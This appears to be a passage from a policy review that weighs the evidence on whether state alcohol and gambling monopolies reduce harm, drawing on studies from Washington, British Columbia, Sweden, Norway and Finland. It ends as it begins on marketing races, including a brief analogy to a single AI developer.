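Admissions for alcoholism, intoxication and alcohol psychosis fell in every age group, and by 20 per cent among those aged 10 to 19. Suicide cases dropped by 1.7 to 11.8 per cent, depending on age, and injuries from falls by 3.6 to 4.9 per cent. Injuries from motor vehicle crashes dropped by 14 per cent in three of the age groups and by 4.4 per cent among people aged 20 to 39. But assaults rose by 6.9 to 14.8 per cent in three groups and dropped only slightly among those aged 20 to 39.

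Hahn and colleagues note that many of these effects were not statistically significant. Other measures may also have contributed, since parliament adopted total consumption theory the same year. Still, the results for teenagers are consistent with beer having become much harder for them to get.

The review omitted several Nordic studies because they never appeared in English. Mäkelä, Rossow and Tryggvesson examined these studies, which cover changes in the sale of medium and strong beer in Finland, Sweden and Norway from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. According to Hahn and colleagues, the three found that alcohol-related illness and arrests for drunkenness increased when grocers began selling beer, and that harm generally declined when the monopoly took back sales. They also found that drinkers switched between strengths of beer more readily than between beer and other drinks. Privatising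 only weaker beer may therefore draw some people away from stronger beer.

### Washington State in 2012

Washington ended its monopoly on spirits in June 2012, after voters approved Initiative 1183. The initiative let any shop larger than 10,000 square feet sell liquor, and the number of outlets rose from about 330 to more than 1,400. Private shops could sell until two in the morning, while state shops had closed by ten at night. The initiative also raised taxes on liquor to protect the state's revenue, and prices rose by 5 to 15 per cent.

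Researchers had better data here than in the earlier cases, but they still reached different conclusions about drinking. *Washington's privatization of liquor* (Barnett, Coe and colleagues, 2020) used a panel of households that record what they buy, and compared purchases in and around Washington's cities with those in ten other states. Monthly liquor purchases rose by about 82 per cent, and total alcohol purchases, measured as pure ethanol, rose by about 26 per cent.

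*Survey Estimates of Changes in Alcohol Use Patterns Following the 2012 Privatization* (Kerr, Williams and colleagues, 2018) found no change in the total alcohol people reported drinking, a drop in spirits and a shift towards more moderate drinking. Washington had also legalised cannabis and cut its beer tax around the time of the privatisation, and the drop in drinking occurred among cannabis users, so the surveys measure the combined result of all three policies.

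Both results may be partly right. People may have bought more liquor to drink at home and less in bars, which would raise household purchases without raising consumption. People also tend to understate their drinking in surveys, but this would affect the comparison only if they understated it more after 2012 than before.

Barnett and colleagues found that households that had bought little or moderate amounts of alcohol bought more after privatisation, but those that had bought the most cut back. Higher prices might explain why the heaviest buyers cut back, since they spend the most on alcohol and have the most to save. The finding is awkward for total consumption theory because, if the pattern is real, average purchases rose greatly without a rise among the people the theory is most concerned about.

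In *Washington's Liquor License System and Alcohol-Related Adverse Health Outcomes*, Phillips, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) looked at hospital admissions, which don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They compared Washington's 39 counties with the 36 counties of Oregon, which kept its liquor monopoly. For each type of admission, they subtracted the change in Oregon from the change in Washington over the same period.

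Phillips and colleagues found no significant effect across Washington State on admissions for accidental injuries or alcohol-related disorders. In metropolitan counties, admissions for accidental injuries rose by 0.289 per 1,000 residents per quarter more than in Oregon, a sizeable increase compared with the previous average of 1.65 for Washington's counties. They estimated that this amounted to about 17,500 extra admissions over two and a half years.

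This result is tentative. Phillips and colleagues ran eight main tests, covering two kinds of admission in the state as a whole and in three types of county, and only this one was significant (p = 0.017). If privatisation had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of at least one result that strong. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

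But the increase occurred in metropolitan counties, where the number of outlets grew most. They gained an average of 46 each, compared with nine in smaller urban counties and fewer than three in rural ones. The estimate grew slightly when Phillips and colleagues replaced Oregon with better-matched counties from eleven other states. When they counted only injured patients whom doctors had also recorded as intoxicated, admissions in metropolitan counties were 23 per cent higher than expected from the comparison.

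Admissions for alcohol-related disorders didn't change in any type of county. These disorders include cirrhosis, which takes years to develop, so a follow-up of two and a half years would miss much of any effect on it. They also include withdrawal and other acute conditions, which should have increased sooner if heavy drinking had risen a lot.

### Crashes, cirrhosis and other harms

The earlier North American privatisations offer little support for the claim that harm rises with sales. In Iowa, night-time crashes fell by 1.6 per cent and liver cirrhosis by 5.5 per cent after the state privatised wine and spirits, even though sales of both had risen. But the study has serious flaws: its mortality data began in 1985, the year private shops started selling wine, and it did not compare Iowa with trends elsewhere. If cirrhosis was falling across the country, Iowa's decline would not be evidence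 of privatisation's effect.

Alberta privatised gradually, finishing in 1994. Researchers estimated that this reduced traffic deaths by 11.3 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 33.9 per cent to a rise of 19 per cent, and they had only one year of data after the final step. Privatisation could therefore have reduced traffic deaths, increased them or had no effect.

Evidence of harm is clearer in British Columbia, because private liquor shops opened alongside government ones at different rates in different areas. Stockwell and colleagues summarise several studies of 89 local areas, most of which they did themselves. Where the private share of shops grew, people drank more, and deaths and hospital admissions due to alcohol increased. The link with hospital admissions held after the researchers allowed for changes in alcohol prices. Owners may have opened private shops where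 they expected demand to grow, and a study of local areas can't fully rule this out.

North Carolina kept its monopoly shops but loosened its rules to let bars and restaurants serve spirits by the glass. Drinking and alcohol-related crashes then increased substantially, according to research described in *Regulating Availability* (Gruenewald, 2011).

Other studies compare places with and without monopolies rather than following a change over time. Hahn and colleagues found 20 such studies and treated them as secondary evidence. Seventeen linked private sales with higher consumption (nine significantly) and four with lower consumption (three significantly). All three studies of cirrhosis found more deaths under private sales (two significantly). The results on driving were mixed. These studies mostly favour monopolies, but heavy drinking may itself make a place less willing to keep a monopoly.

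Most researchers use alcohol sales as a proxy for harm. This is reasonable up to a point, because drinking more generally causes more disease. But shop sales leave out alcohol that people brew at home, smuggle or bring back from abroad. If privatisation makes legal alcohol easier to buy, some customers will switch from those sources to shops, and sales will rise by more than drinking does. Wagenaar and Holder looked for such a shift across Iowa's state borders and found no evidence of one. Sales probably overstate the rise in drinking by more in the Nordic countries, where people often buy alcohol while travelling.

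### Modelling the end of Systembolaget

Sweden still has its monopoly, so Stockwell and colleagues built a model to estimate what would happen without it under two scenarios. In the first, three times as many private liquor stores replace Systembolaget's stores. In the second, all of Sweden's 6,900 grocery shops sell alcohol.

Stockwell and colleagues first estimated how much each feature of the market would change, using Canadian and American privatisations and the advice of Swedish experts. They then took the effect of each change from earlier research and added the effects together. The table shows their estimates for recorded alcohol, then for all alcohol. We added the sums for recorded alcohol.

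| Change | Private liquor stores | Grocery shops |
|---|---|---|
| More outlets | +9.5% | +16.4% |
| Sunday opening | +1.0% | +1.2% |
| Longer hours on other days | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| Higher average prices | −2.8% | −1.4% |
| Lower prices for the cheapest drinks | +13.3% | +16.7% |
| More promotion | +2.5% | +5.0% |
| Sum, recorded alcohol | +27.3% | +42.7% |
| Total, including unrecorded alcohol | +20.0% | +31.2% |

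The last two rows differ because Swedes would buy less alcohol from abroad and other unrecorded sources. Average consumption would rise from 9.2 litres of pure alcohol a year to about 11 or 12 litres, roughly the level in Denmark and Germany.

Almost half of the increase in the first scenario comes from the cheapest drinks. Stockwell and colleagues assume that average prices would rise slightly but that the lowest prices would fall by 12 to 21 per cent, as they had found when comparing private and government shops in British Columbia. They based drinkers' response to those lower prices on evidence from another Canadian province, Saskatchewan. Much of the estimate therefore depends on whether these Canadian patterns of pricing and drinking would hold in Sweden. The estimate for outlets also extrapolates well beyond the available studies, which covered much smaller changes than a fifteenfold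 increase in the density of shops.

The researchers then estimated how many deaths drinking caused. For each disease, they multiplied the share of people at each level of drinking by the extra risk at that level, and added up the results to get the average excess risk in the population, E. The fraction of deaths from the disease due to alcohol is E ÷ (E + 1). For example, if E is 0.25, alcohol causes 20 per cent of those deaths.

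Suppose there are 100 such deaths, of which alcohol causes 20. If people drink more and alcohol's share rises to 25 per cent, the 80 deaths from other causes stay the same but now make up 75 per cent of the total, so the total must be about 107, with alcohol causing 27. Stockwell and colleagues repeated this calculation for many conditions, by age and sex. They estimated 763 extra deaths a year with private liquor stores, an increase of 47 per cent in deaths due to alcohol, and 1,234 with grocery sales, an increase of 76 per cent.

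These figures seem to fit a rule of thumb that Hahn and colleagues cite, in which the number of heavy drinkers grows with the square of average consumption. Under that rule, a 20 per cent rise in consumption should increase the number of heavy drinkers by 44 per cent (1.20² = 1.44), and a 31.2 per cent rise should increase it by 72 per cent (1.312² ≈ 1.72). The model's increases are slightly larger, at 47 and 76 per cent.

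The match is largely a coincidence. Stockwell and colleagues assumed, as is usual, that light drinking protects against some heart disease, so their starting figure of 1,629 deaths is the 2,081 deaths that alcohol causes minus the 452 cardiovascular deaths that it prevents. When people drink more, much of this protection disappears, which accounts for 305 of the 763 extra deaths in the first scenario and 516 of the 1,234 in the second. Without the cardiovascular deaths, deaths rise by 22 and 35 per cent, only slightly faster than consumption and much more slowly than its square.

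Many researchers now doubt that light drinking protects the heart. If it doesn't, Stockwell and colleagues say they may have underestimated the total harm. But the percentage increases would also be calculated from a higher baseline, so the figures of 47 and 76 per cent depend heavily on a disputed assumption.

As a check, Stockwell and colleagues used a second method, based on how deaths and crimes in Sweden had risen and fallen with alcohol consumption between 1987 and 2015. It gave 850 extra deaths a year in the first scenario and 1,418 in the second, increases of 25 and 42 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with those from the first method, because they are increases in all deaths from alcoholic cirrhosis, injury and suicide, including those unrelated to drinking.

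Stockwell and colleagues find the similar totals reassuring, but the two methods differ on the causes. With private liquor stores, the first method predicts 119 more deaths from injury and the second predicts 399. The uncertainty range for the larger figure includes the smaller one, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the gap makes the similar totals less reassuring. The second method also predicts 21 per cent more assaults if Sweden privatises, whereas hospital admissions for assault mostly rose in 1977, when Sweden extended its monopoly.

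The uncertainty ranges are too narrow, as Stockwell and colleagues admit. For the first method, they include uncertainty about how much more people would drink but not about how many of them would die. Adding the separate effects together is also a compromise between research suggesting that combined policies have less effect than the sum of their parts and arguments that they have more. The model may also underestimate the harm because it leaves out private shops' laxer checks on age and drunkenness.

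Systembolaget, whose future was at stake, funded a companion review that supplied the model's evidence on opening days and outlets, according to *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (Guindon, Li and colleagues, 2025). The review found that one more day of sale raises consumption by 3.4 per cent. That figure has some independent support. A later review, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, found that one day fewer lowers consumption by 3.6 per cent, and in a controlled trial in parts of Sweden in 2000 and 2001, Saturday opening raised sales by 3.7 per cent. The model's more important assumptions, about cheap drinks, have no similar check.

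### The Finnish model

Sherk and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Swedish model, applied much the same method to Finland as it was in 2018, when Alko sold about 38 per cent of the country's alcohol and grocers could sell drinks of up to 5.5 per cent. They estimated that if Finland let grocers sell all alcohol, alcohol use would rise by 9.0 per cent and deaths due to alcohol by 14.6 per cent. If Finland gave Alko sole rights to sell drinks above 3.5 per cent and adopted Swedish opening hours and shop numbers, they estimated that use would fall by 15.8 per cent and deaths by 21.7 per cent.

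Privatisation has a smaller effect in the Finnish model than in the Swedish one, partly because Finland had already privatised so much. Deaths again change by less than under the square rule, which would give a 19 per cent increase (1.09²) and a 29 per cent fall (0.842²). The estimated increase in deaths after privatisation is very uncertain, ranging from 1.5 to 27.7 per cent.

Sherk and colleagues estimate that if Finland expanded its alcohol monopoly, recorded consumption would fall by 23 per cent, but that Finns would make up about a third of the fall by bringing more alcohol home from their travels. This is one of the few estimates of what a government would gain by expanding a monopoly.

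### How far to trust the reviews

Reviewers agree that privatising alcohol sales increases drinking. In *Alcohol Excessive Consumption*, the Community Preventive Services Task Force used Hahn and colleagues' review to recommend against further privatisation where the government still controls sales. It called the evidence strong, but said that more research is needed on how privatisation is related to binge drinking and to harm.

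*The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* (Gapstur, Mariosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a new assessment of the evidence by a group of experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO. The group examined 13 studies of monopolies that governments had weakened or dissolved. In Poland, consumption rose by 9 per cent after the monopoly ended in 1990, though the increase was not statistically significant at the usual level. Most of the other studies also found more drinking or more heavy drinking. The group found "sufficient evidence" that monopolies or other coordinated sets of alcohol policies reduce consumption. Stockwell and Room, who have both argued for monopolies, co-wrote the report.

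That conclusion is about consumption, but the agency had separately found sufficient evidence that drinking less or stopping lowers the risk of cancers of the mouth and oesophagus. Together, these findings indirectly suggest that monopolies prevent some cancers, though no privatisation study has followed people long enough to count cancer cases.

Guindon and colleagues assessed 32 existing reviews of alcohol policy and judged Hahn and colleagues' to be at low risk of bias. In an older overview, Martineau and colleagues called reviews of privatisation and re-monopolisation "low quality", but Guindon and colleagues rated that overview at high risk of bias. Hahn and colleagues' review is still limited by the studies it included, all of which they rated as only fair in execution.

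There are also fewer studies than the number of reviews suggests. Guindon and colleagues found three reviews that dealt with privatisation or monopolies, which together drew on 16 separate studies. Hahn and colleagues' review included 15 of them. Later reviews that reach the same conclusion are therefore based largely on the same research.

The rise in sales is still hard to explain away, because it appeared in different countries, with different drinks and over several decades, often despite higher prices. Even in Iowa, where researchers disagree most, both teams found a rise that lasted about three years. The size and duration of the effect are much less certain. The best evidence on harm comes from Nordic beer, British Columbia's private shops and injuries in Washington's cities. It suggests that privatisation does some damage, but it doesn't support a precise estimate of deaths. The results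 also can't show whether strictly licensed private shops would have worked as well as a monopoly, because the rules usually changed along with the owner.

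## Did gambling monopolies reduce harm once gambling moved online?

Norway cut gambling, and probably gambling problems, when it replaced private slot machines with fewer state ones. It has since kept much of its online gambling away from foreign websites. Finland's monopoly lost about half of the country's online gambling to the same websites, and will give up its exclusive right to online betting and casino games in July 2027.

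People who want to avoid an alcohol monopoly have to travel, smuggle or brew, but anyone with a phone can avoid a gambling monopoly by using a foreign casino site. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority (2024) notes that online gambling is less tied to any one country's law and that older methods of control have become less effective. Governments therefore track channelisation, the share of residents' gambling that is done with legally authorised operators.

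*A scoping review of routinely collected linked data in research on gambling* describes Norway and Finland as the only European countries with fully public gambling monopolies and finds little research on whether such monopolies reduce harm. Most of the good evidence is about Norway's slot machines.

### Norway replaces its slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, which over 100 private operators ran in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. By 2005 the machines took 45 per cent of all the money Norwegians lost on legal gambling. The government decided to give the state company Norsk Tipping the sole right to run them. The private operators fought this through three levels of Norwegian courts and lost. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, describe three steps:

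- In July 2006 the government banned machines from accepting banknotes, so players could pay only with coins.
- In July 2007 it removed the private machines altogether.
- From 2009 Norsk Tipping brought in new terminals, called Multix, about a fifth as many as before. Players had to use a personal card, which let a central server enforce a maximum loss. They could also set lower limits or bar themselves from playing.

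Rossow and Hansen (2016), in *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway*, suggest that the restrictions were politically possible partly because the press covered gambling problems and the state made up for lost revenue.

In school surveys of 13- to 19-year-olds, fewer teenagers gambled at every level, from occasional to excessive, after the first step, the banknote ban. Problem gambling also fell between 2005 and 2006 on two screening tests. Private firms still owned the machines then, so the monopoly can't have caused this drop. The share of teenagers who gambled at all fell from 78.5 per cent in 2002 to 64.3 per cent in 2010. The researchers mainly credited the machine reforms, though much else could have changed in eight years.

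The second step let researchers survey the same adults before and after a ban. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) reports on 1,293 people who had played the machines and were surveyed twice during 2007. After the ban, they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems, and even the most active players cut back. The study found no sign of an illegal machine market or of people switching to other games. Other gambling also fell, perhaps because people who stopped visiting the machines also stopped buying other games offered nearby.

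This is good evidence of a short-term effect. But the study had no comparison group, and a sample of gamblers will include some who were about to cut back anyway. It also ended before the state terminals arrived, so it measured the effect of a ban rather than a monopoly.

Engebø and colleagues followed the market for longer, using telephone surveys of 28,251 people. The table shows their model's estimates of the share of Norwegians who had taken part in each kind of gambling in the past year.

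| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Machine gambling fell by about 17 percentage points after the first period, while bingo halls and foreign websites each gained 0.6 points. Bingo halls still had games resembling the old machines, and more women began going to them. So only a few players switched to bingo halls or foreign sites. But these figures count people rather than money, and a small group who moved to foreign sites could have lost a great deal there.

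Measures of harm fell as well. Calls to the national gambling helpline dropped from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a fall of nearly 70 per cent, while total losses on legal gambling fell by 33 per cent. The share of adults with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems was 5.5 per cent in 2005, 3.6 per cent in 2008, 4.4 per cent in 2010 and 3.0 per cent in 2013, though the surveys differed in method.

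There are three reasons for caution about the long-term trend. Gambling participation also fell in Sweden and Denmark, which had no such reform, although Sweden's decline was more gradual. The telephone surveys had a response rate of only about 10 per cent in June 2010 and 4 per cent ten years later. The paper also has at least one author employed by Norway's gambling regulator. But the drop in machine gambling was far too large for any of this to explain, and calls to the helpline fell at the same time.

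### Testing total consumption theory on gamblers

The helpline figures fit total consumption theory, since calls from people in trouble fell by more than gambling as a whole. In *The total consumption model applied to gambling*, Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024) tested the theory using account records, which, unlike surveys, don't depend on customers' memory or honesty. The records covered about 40,000 Norsk Tipping customers, a random 2 per cent of everyone who had used the company in 2019.

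Rossow and colleagues kept the 39,475 customers who had lost money over the year and sorted them into 14 groups by age and sex. They classed anyone who had lost over 13,000 kroner (about $1,300), the top 5 per cent of the whole sample, as gambling excessively. In earlier research, about 30 per cent of customers who lost slightly more than this reported at least two kinds of harm.

Average losses ranged from 1,240 kroner among women aged 18 to 25 to 5,929 kroner among men aged 56 to 65. The share of a group gambling excessively was 1.76 percentage points higher for each extra 1,000 kroner in the group's average loss.

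Duffy's objection applies here too, since heavy gamblers raise their group's average. Rossow and colleagues therefore also checked whether light gamblers lost more in groups with higher averages, using this equation:

ln(loss at a given percentile) = a + b × ln(average loss)

When average losses were 1 per cent higher, losses were 1.27 per cent higher for light gamblers (the 25th percentile), 1.02 per cent higher for the median gambler and 0.74 per cent higher for heavy gamblers (the 95th percentile). These differences (the coefficient b) were all clearly above zero, so light and heavy gambling rose together, a pattern that a handful of big losers can't produce.

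The result supports the weaker form of the theory and counts against Ledermann's strict one. If losses followed a lognormal curve with a fixed spread, b would be 1 at every percentile, but heavy gamblers' losses rose more slowly than the average loss. Norsk Tipping's loss limits may be the reason, since they cap the largest losses.

The study compared different groups in a single year and lacked data on income. Men in their late fifties may lose more at every level because they have more to spend. So the results can't show that lowering average gambling will also lower heavy gambling. The slot machine ban is better evidence for that. The accounts also omit gambling on foreign websites, which may have no limits.

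### The state opens an online casino

In 2014 Norsk Tipping began offering casino games, bingo and scratch games online to draw players away from foreign sites. Customers had to set a personal loss limit, and the company also imposed a maximum.

A study that surveyed 5,809 people in 2013 and again in 2015 found some evidence in favor of this plan. Half of those who played online casino or bingo games in 2013 had stopped by 2015, and half of the rest were using the new state games. But few people played such games in 2013, so these fractions describe a small group.

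For the population as a whole, the state casino seems to have added players without reducing the number on foreign sites. Participation in online casino and similar games more than tripled between the second and third periods in the table, while participation on foreign websites barely changed. Engebø and colleagues argue that foreign sites would have grown without the state casino. They cite two consultancies' estimates that such games grew by 65 and 93 per cent across Europe between 2013 and 2018, and note that foreign firms were spending more on television advertising in Norway. Their argument is plausible, but it is still a guess because there is no comparison country.

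The state casino has kept growing. According to *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report by the gambling regulator Lotteritilsynet, the KongKasino site had over 200,000 players five years after its early slump and 400,000 in 2025. Nearly 50,000 of them joined in the last year. The average player's monthly loss is falling, as Norsk Tipping points out, but an influx of casual players would lower the average even if nobody else lost less. Across all of Norsk Tipping's games, about 5,100 customers a month lose more than 10,000 kroner each.

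Lotteritilsynet worries about how this growth will affect problem gambling, and doubts that the company's measures are strong enough. A state casino has to be attractive enough to compete with foreign ones, so it may also attract people who would otherwise have used neither.

### How much did problem gambling fall after 2019?

In 2019 a University of Bergen survey classed 1.4 per cent of Norwegian adults, about 55,000 people, as problem gamblers. The European Gaming and Betting Association, a trade body for private operators, cited the increase since the previous survey as evidence against the monopoly (SBC News, *Norway's monopoly brought into question as problem gambling rates increase*, 2020).

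In the next survey, in 2022, the number was 23,000. Finland's health ministry then used the result to defend monopolies in *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*. The number of people at moderate risk also fell, from 122,000 to 93,000, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. Together, the two groups shrank by about a third, from 177,000 to 116,000.

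The fall was statistically significant, but "halving" overstates its precision. Only about a third of the people invited in 2019 replied, and 1.4 per cent of some 9,000 respondents is about 126 people. The starting year also matters, because much of the improvement reversed a recent rise. The combined share of moderate-risk and problem gamblers was 3.0 per cent in 2013, 3.2 in 2015, 4.5 in 2019 and 2.9 in 2022.

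Ståle Pallesen, one of the Bergen researchers, suggested three causes: less gambling advertising, tighter payment restrictions by banks, and a national debt register introduced in 2019. Norsk Tipping had also tightened its loss limits. The pandemic also came between the two surveys, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

When the University of Bergen surveyed its 2019 respondents again, about the same share had gambled in the past year (65.6 per cent of those who replied, compared with 65.7 per cent before). Some may have gambled less, or on safer games. People with gambling problems were also less likely to answer the follow-up, so it is a poor guide to what happened to them.

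More recent signs are less encouraging. The government's action plan, *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029*, says later figures from Norsk Tipping show some increase in problem gambling, especially among young men. First-time calls to the helpline rose by 44 per cent in 2025, from 391 to 562, almost entirely because of online casinos. A joint survey of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden should provide a better comparison. Focus Gaming News' *New joint Nordic gaming study begins collecting data* said the results would appear in spring 2026, but Norway's regulator later expected them in the autumn.

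### When the monopoly's own systems fail

Loss limits and self-exclusion protect people only if the software works. For four months in 2024, customers using Norsk Tipping's app on an iPhone or iPad could not bar themselves from gambling. The regulator fined the company 36 million kroner.

That was one of four fines in 2025 totalling 117 million kroner, according to Lotteri- og stiftelsestilsynet's *Årsrapport 2025*. The largest, 46 million, was for a fault that gave players in syndicates better odds in extra lottery draws for about ten years. Another 25 million was for a draw in April 2025 that picked 52 wrong winners of million-kroner prizes, and 10 million was for telling thousands of customers that they had won far more than they had. The chief executive resigned after the false prize messages, according to Focus Gaming News' *CEO steps down after thousands falsely informed of big Eurojackpot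 wins*.

The dispute over the April draw ended only in August 2026, when Norsk Tipping settled with 16,968 customers it had left out by offering them a free draw with 3 million kroner in prizes. SBC News' *Norsk Tipping resolves lottery dispute but can Norway's monopoly ever escape scrutiny?* (2026) also reports that the regulator had in May ordered better customer checks at KongKasino.

Most of these faults made the lotteries unfair rather than more addictive. They still matter for harm because the company wants customers to choose big lotteries over casino games, and people are less likely to do so if they distrust the lotteries. The self-exclusion failure was more directly linked to harm. Private companies' software fails too, but a fault at a dominant operator affects most of the legal market at once.

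A monopoly can also spread an improvement quickly. In November 2025, after the regulator complained, Norsk Tipping made its buttons for pausing and self-exclusion easier to find. Self-exclusions from all games tripled, and those from KongKasino rose by 350 per cent.

### Finland loses its online customers

Finland merged its three gambling monopolies into one company, Veikkaus, in 2017. Veikkaus cut the number of its slot machines from about 18,500 in 2019 to fewer than 9,100 in 2022. It also required machine players to identify themselves from January 2021 and to set loss limits from September 2021.

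Foreign websites took a large part of Finland's gambling market. In 2023 the competition authority estimated that Finns spent 520 to 590 million euros a year on them. *Renewal of the Finnish gambling legislation* (Nikkinen, 2025) puts this at half of what Finns spend on online gambling and about a third of what they spend on all gambling.

*The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) studied two natural experiments using Veikkaus's records and found little sign that the company drove its machine players online by removing their machines.

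During the pandemic, between November 2020 and May 2021, slot machines stayed open in the district of North Savo but closed in neighbouring Central Finland. The amount people staked fell by about 40 per cent in Central Finland compared with North Savo. Some people moved to other gambling in shops and similar places, but online gambling with Veikkaus did not increase significantly. When the machines reopened, gambling returned to the level expected from North Savo's trend, so the six-month closure did not lastingly reduce it.

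In the second experiment, Buri and colleagues followed individual players after a shop or bar closed its machines in 2022 or 2023, and compared them with players whose usual venues kept theirs. Stakes on machines fell by 15.5 per cent and total stakes by 5.9 per cent. About two-thirds of the money that players had put into the closed machines went into other machines. The 20 per cent of players who gambled most also shifted some money to other types of game, but even they staked less overall.

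Closing some machines therefore does much less than closing all of them, which may help explain why Norway's ban had such a large effect. A serious gap in the study is that Veikkaus has no record of what its customers spend on foreign sites, which survey data suggest the heaviest gamblers are the most likely to use. Google searches for online casinos did not differ significantly between the two districts during the pandemic closures, but searches are a rough guide to spending.

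The Finnish government concluded that the system had failed. In its *Government proposal to Parliament for legislation on a new gambling system*, the government complained that foreign companies profited from Finns without paying tax or taking responsibility for gambling problems. Parliament approved a new law by a wide margin, and the president confirmed it on 16 January 2026. From July 2027, licensed private firms may offer online betting and casino games (Schröder 2026, *Finland's Gambling Market Reform*). Veikkaus keeps the exclusive right to lotteries, scratchcards, slot machines in shops and bars, and physical casinos.

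Licensed firms will have to check customers' ages and identities, watch for signs of harm, and let people bar themselves from every licensed site at once. Nikkinen still sees a contradiction in the reform, because the government wants both less harm and more revenue, and it admits that marketing will probably increase. The law also leaves slot machines in shops, where people with a gambling problem can hardly avoid them.

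Veikkaus supports the end of its own online monopoly. Its chief executive, Olli Sarekoski, told SBC News that Veikkaus has strict limits on losses, marketing and jackpots, while foreign sites have none. He expects the new rules to be looser for Veikkaus and the same for every licensed firm. If he is right, people who move from foreign sites to licensed ones will gain some protection, but existing Veikkaus customers may lose some.

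### What channelisation figures are worth

Sarekoski hopes the reform will raise Finland's channelisation to 80 per cent or slightly more. Norsk Tipping says it already has 65 per cent of Norway's online casino market and 88 per cent of sports betting. BOS, a Swedish trade body for online gambling firms, puts overall rates at about 85 per cent in Sweden and 48 per cent in Finland, compared with 91.5 per cent in Norway and 91 per cent in Denmark, according to Focus Gaming News' *Swedish report hails drop in problem gambling rates*. If those figures are right, a monopoly like Norway's and a system of licensed private firms like Denmark's can do equally well.

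But these claims come from interested parties, who may not be measuring the same thing. Channelisation can be measured by players, by the money they stake or by the money they lose. Suppose a country's residents stake 1,000 euros on a state lottery that pays out half, and 5,000 euros at a foreign casino that pays out 96 per cent. They lose 500 euros on the lottery and 200 at the casino. Channelisation is 71 per cent measured by losses but 17 per cent measured by stakes.

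*Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling* (Marionneau, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 Nordic reports on unlicensed gambling and found that the estimates varied widely and often relied on data that outsiders couldn't inspect. Karolinska Institutet's *Uncertain measurement of unlicensed online gambling may mislead policymakers* (2026) says that the industry often cites falling channelisation as a reason not to tighten the rules. State companies also have an interest in these estimates. Norsk Tipping looks better when channelisation is high, while a low estimate helped Veikkaus argue for change.

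Norway's regulator puts the country's unregulated market at 1.7 to 2.0 billion kroner, more than it estimated for the year before. Because the two estimates used different sources, it declines to say that the market grew. The data firm H2 Gambling Capital had earlier estimated that spending outside Norway's monopoly fell from 600 million to 200 million euros, a figure that Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health quoted with approval. A fall is plausible because participation on foreign sites had stayed flat while online gambling boomed, but its size is uncertain.

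### Keeping foreign sites out

Norway blocks foreign gambling in three main ways. Banks must stop payments to and from unlicensed operators, a rule that became more effective in 2019. Foreign firms may not advertise, and since 2021 the ban has also covered companies that carry advertising on channels broadcast from abroad. Since January 2025, internet providers have had to block websites that the regulator names and show visitors a notice that the site is illegal.

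By early 2026 Norway's regulator had warned more than 400 websites and blocked 238, which belonged to 71 companies. Many others stopped targeting Norwegians after a warning. Some blocked companies changed their web address or redirected visitors to a new one, so the regulator had to start again. The notices shown to visitors may still help people who didn't know they were on an illegal site, since half of Norwegians don't know, or aren't sure, who may legally offer gambling.

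The people with the worst gambling problems still seem to use foreign casinos. In 2025, online casinos were the main or only problem in 422 first-time helpline calls. Callers mentioned only foreign operators in 273 of these, both foreign operators and Norsk Tipping in 110, and only Norsk Tipping in 15. The state casino's loss limits may be preventing serious problems, or people who reach those limits may be moving to sites that have none. Either way, blocking probably deters casual players more than the heavy gamblers who most need protection.

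Young people can also start gambling where neither the monopoly nor the website blocks apply. *Ungdomsundersøkelse om penge og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2025* (Pallesen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 9,000 Norwegians aged 12 to 17. In the past year, 18.8 per cent had gambled for money, and 15.5 per cent had bet with "skins", decorative items from video games that can be worth real money. Teenagers who did this were much more likely to have gambling problems, though the survey can't show which came first. Norsk Tipping reports that its youngest customers already play like experienced gamblers when they arrive.

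Under its new law, Finland will try to block foreign gambling sites through their suppliers. From 2028, licensed operators may use only software from licensed makers. The government's proposal bars those makers from supplying illegal operators, so a software company would have to choose between the two markets. This could be harder to evade than a website block, but only if the illegal operators depend on companies that want a Finnish licence.

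Both countries gave a state company exclusive rights by law, but Norway's company appears to have kept a far larger share of its country's online gambling. With only two countries to compare, and no reliable measure of that share, we can't attribute the difference to blocking alone. A monopoly over a digital product has little control over its use unless the state can also restrict outside suppliers. Norway's experience suggests that a state can partly do this.

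## Did monopolies prevent marketing races?

A marketing race is competition in which each seller must promote its product harder because its rivals do. A monopoly has no rivals, so in theory it should prevent such a race, and supporters of a single AI developer hope for something similar. The history of tobacco partly supports this. Asian cigarette monopolies advertised little until foreign competitors arrived, when some began advertising much more. But other monopolies, including American state lotteries, advertise heavily without a direct rival.

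### What a sole seller gains from advertising

Advertising can take customers from a rival or bring new customers into the market. Suppose four cigarette companies each have a quarter of the market. A campaign costs $1 million, takes $1.5 million of profit from the other three companies, and brings in $400,000 of profit from new smokers, which all four companies share equally. The company that runs it gains $1.6 million for its $1 million, so all four run one. The customers they take from one another cancel out, so each company spends $1 million to earn $400,000. A company that stopped alone would lose more than it saved, so the campaigns continue, as does the extra smoking they cause.

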